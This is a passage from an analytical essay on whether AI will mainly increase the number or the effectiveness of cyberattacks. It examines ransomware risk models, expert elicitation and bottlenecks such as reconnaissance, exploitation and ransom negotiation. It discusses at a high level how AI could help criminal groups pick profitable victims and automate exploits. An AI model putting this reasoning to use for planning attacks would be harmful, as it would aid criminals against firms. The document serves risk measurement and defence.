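Many criminals may spend almost no time researching their victims. Herley argued that researching ordinary victims cost more than the information was worth, and AI can't save research labour for attackers who already skip it. They could use AI to start researching victims, which would lead to better attacks but not necessarily more of them. The scale argument is therefore strongest for groups that already do careful research by hand, such as fraudsters who study a company before imitating its suppliers.

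The bound of 1.24 also assumes that attackers keep the same budget and method. Cheaper attempts would make more victims worth attacking, as in the break-even calculation, and this could draw new money into the business. Cheap research could also reduce later costs, because a group that examined more firms could find more with a simple, well-known weakness and would then spend less on writing exploits.

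Rodriguez and colleagues face a similar problem. They propose tracking the cost of attacks as economists track inflation, by measuring how AI changes the price of a "basket" of typical attacks. If attackers switch to whichever attacks become cheap, a fixed basket will understate how much they gain. The researchers intend to update the basket, but they can add a new kind of attack only after somebody has noticed it.

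### How risk models count these phases

Murray and colleagues, who work with the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published a model in December 2025 that can account for increases in both the number and the effectiveness of attacks. It calculates expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

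Their most detailed scenario concerns ransomware groups of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized firms. The researchers estimate that without AI there are ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of technical success. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives expected losses of $102 million a year.

The model multiplies its factors, so a 24% increase in attempts would add as much harm as a 24% increase in the chance of success. It is hard to decide which factor the pre-compromise phases belong to.

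Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its successive steps, which are based on the tactics in the MITRE matrix. They give Reconnaissance and Resource Development a probability of 100% because an attempt can't begin until both are complete. They recognise that attackers can do this work well or badly and that AI could improve it, but they say the improvement should appear as a higher probability of success in later steps. If an attacker failed completely at reconnaissance, the model would show fewer attempts.

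This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same effect twice, but it only works if somebody remembers to adjust the other factors. To save time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask their experts about any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success. They therefore never asked directly how AI would affect Reconnaissance or Resource Development, and the chance of success for both stays at 100% however capable the AI becomes.

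The number of attempts could still capture the effect. Murray and colleagues estimate that an average attempt takes 4.25 days of work, assuming that half of all attempts fail after one day, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days. They think one of the most time-consuming steps is going through scan results to decide which firms are worth attacking, but they don't say how long this takes.

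Suppose it takes one of the 4.25 days. If AI did it instantly, each attempt would take 3.25 days, and a group could make about 262 attempts a year instead of 200. The expected harm would rise from $102 million to $134 million a year. But if the experts left the number of attempts at 200 and saw no reason to change the later steps, the model would still give $102 million. It would leave out about $32 million of harm a year that it could have included by raising the number of attempts.

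Murray and colleagues linked the number of attempts to a model's score on BountyBench, which tests finding and exploiting software flaws. If an AI system became excellent at sorting scan results but no better at exploitation, its score and the estimated number of attempts would stay the same.

The number of attempts was not the largest cause of change in any of the nine scenarios. This seems to count against the scale argument, but the result relies heavily on estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five experts. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario. In that scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The number of attempts is a quantity, so the model may have underestimated how much AI would increase it.

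The simulated experts expected few extra attempts partly because groups would lack the infrastructure to support them. If they are right, attack infrastructure limits the number of attacks, and AI that made it easier to obtain would ease that limit. The risk model can't show this effect while Resource Development stays at 100%, unless the experts raise their estimates of the number of attempts.

The effect of better target selection could be missed in a similar way. The simulated experts mostly thought that AI would have little effect on whether victims paid, because payment depends on a firm's finances, backups and insurance. AI can't change these for a particular firm, but it can help a group find rich firms with poor backups.

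Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000. If better target selection raised that share to 60%, the group's income would double. The harm in the model would rise by only about 20%, because each victim also loses about $650,000 in recovery costs. The model would therefore understate how attractive these attacks had become, unless the experts also predicted that higher profits would draw in more groups.

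An earlier study did not estimate the number of attempts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divided an attack on a large American company into six parts, including the number of attackers and the attempts they make each year. They asked experts about only one part, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware, and chose it because several benchmarks already test coding.

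The experts put the chance at 25% without AI, 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Current models can probably solve those tasks. The estimates come from only five experts, after the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

If the other factors stayed the same, the rise from 25% to 30–35% would increase expected harm by 20–40%. If reconnaissance has the average cost found in the Google survey, making it free would increase the number of attempts by 24%, which is within that range. The study therefore gives no reason to think that malware matters more than reconnaissance. It measured malware and not reconnaissance because a suitable benchmark existed for malware.

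### Exploitation and getting paid

Critics of the scale argument can accept that AI makes reconnaissance cheap and still think the main limit on attacks comes later, possibly at exploitation. The human experts Murray and colleagues consulted described technical work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, as the most time-consuming part of an attack, and thought AI could drastically reduce it. Weaponisation was also the most expensive phase in the Google survey. AI is already automating this work outside the laboratory, as the exploit_agent system shows.

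Automated exploitation can increase the number of attacks too. An exploit works on every organisation that runs the vulnerable software, so each new exploit gives the attacker a new group of possible victims. A criminal with a steady supply of exploits might do well by attacking whoever is vulnerable, without researching targets first.

Attacks could also improve a lot after the victim has been chosen. In the ransomware scenario, a group that has found a firm with a weak system has only a 60% chance of getting in and then a 50% chance of running its code. Its 200 attempts produce about 13 successes. If every technical step always worked, every attempt would succeed, but the group would have time for only about 85, because a completed attack takes ten days of work, compared with 4.25 for the average attempt now. That is more than six times as many successes, and far more than the survey's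 bound for free reconnaissance.

Getting paid may be a tighter limit, since only about four of the roughly 13 technical successes a year lead to a ransom. The human experts thought that payment depends largely on company policy, and that victims can call on professional negotiators. They also argued that technical skill isn't the hardest barrier to entering the business. Many groups rent their ransomware from a larger operation, and LockBit, once the biggest of these, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. An unknown group may also struggle to convince victims that its threats are credible.

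If negotiation is the limit, automating reconnaissance would increase the number of attacks only up to a point. Suppose a group can handle 24 negotiations a year and each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success. It would need about 375 attempts to fill that capacity. Any more would produce victims it had no time to negotiate with. The group would do better to use automated research to find firms that would pay more, so AI would mainly make attacks more profitable.

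AI might also take over the negotiations, which would raise this limit. The human experts disagreed strongly about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at extracting payment.

Some attackers may not want to carry out more attacks. Several experts doubted that groups would use the extra capacity, since each attack increases the risk of attracting the police. Murray and colleagues see no shortage of victims, because there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms worldwide and many install security updates late. Something else therefore limits a group that makes 200 attempts a year, such as a lack of labour or a fear of arrest. Saving labour would lead the group to make more attempts only if a lack of labour is the limit.

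### Observations that would favour each side

The different views predict different changes as criminals adopt AI.

| Main limit before AI | Changes to expect as AI removes it |
|---|---|
| Labour before the break-in | Each group attempts more attacks with about the same success rate, and researches victims who used to be too small to bother with |
| Exploitation | More break-ins follow soon after software companies publish security updates, and victims have little in common except the software they use |
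| Getting paid | Once AI can negotiate or collect money, ransom payments rise faster than break-ins |

If getting paid is what limits criminals and AI doesn't remove that limit, break-ins should rise while total payments stay roughly the same. The price of stolen access should also fall, because more criminals would be trying to sell access to networks that few buyers have time to exploit. A fall in price alone would be weak evidence, since it could also happen if break-ins became cheaper and buyers used all the access on sale. Investigators would also need to track the number of sales and ransom payments.

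The number of attempts per group would be the most direct evidence for the scale argument, but it is hard to find. Criminals publish their successes to pressure victims and rarely record their failures publicly. Murray and colleagues had to derive their figure of 200 from rough estimates of 150, 350 and 400, and they consider anything from 75 to 500 plausible. That range is too wide to detect a real increase from 200 to 250.

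Published totals don't help much. One total for 2022 is 493 million ransomware attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 people carry out these attacks, so each would have made about 450 attempts a day. The total probably includes every phishing email or scan as an attempt. A rise in such a total could mean that criminals scan more often, without attacking any more firms.

Leaked or seized records of a criminal group could provide better evidence. If the members' messages showed that they spent half their time choosing victims, automating that work fully could double their output, but the gain would be small if they spent only 5% of their time on it. Investigators should also look for firms that the group had researched but never had time to attack. A long list would suggest that later stages limited the group's output, since it already had more suitable victims than it could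 attack.

A controlled experiment could separate the effects more clearly. Testers could give teams of security professionals the same budget and the simulated population of 10,000 firms, with a small network behind each firm that a team might attack. Some teams would have no AI, some would have it only before the break-in, some only from the break-in onwards, and some throughout. Testers would record the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and the simulated income.

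If using AI before the break-in raised the number of attempts without changing the success rate, that would directly support the scale argument. If it instead raised the share of viable firms among the targets, better selection would be the more important effect. If neither changed much until the teams also had AI for the break-in, the result would favor the critics who point to exploitation. The experiment couldn't settle whether getting paid is the real limit, because the testers would decide in advance which simulated firms pay and how long each negotiation takes.
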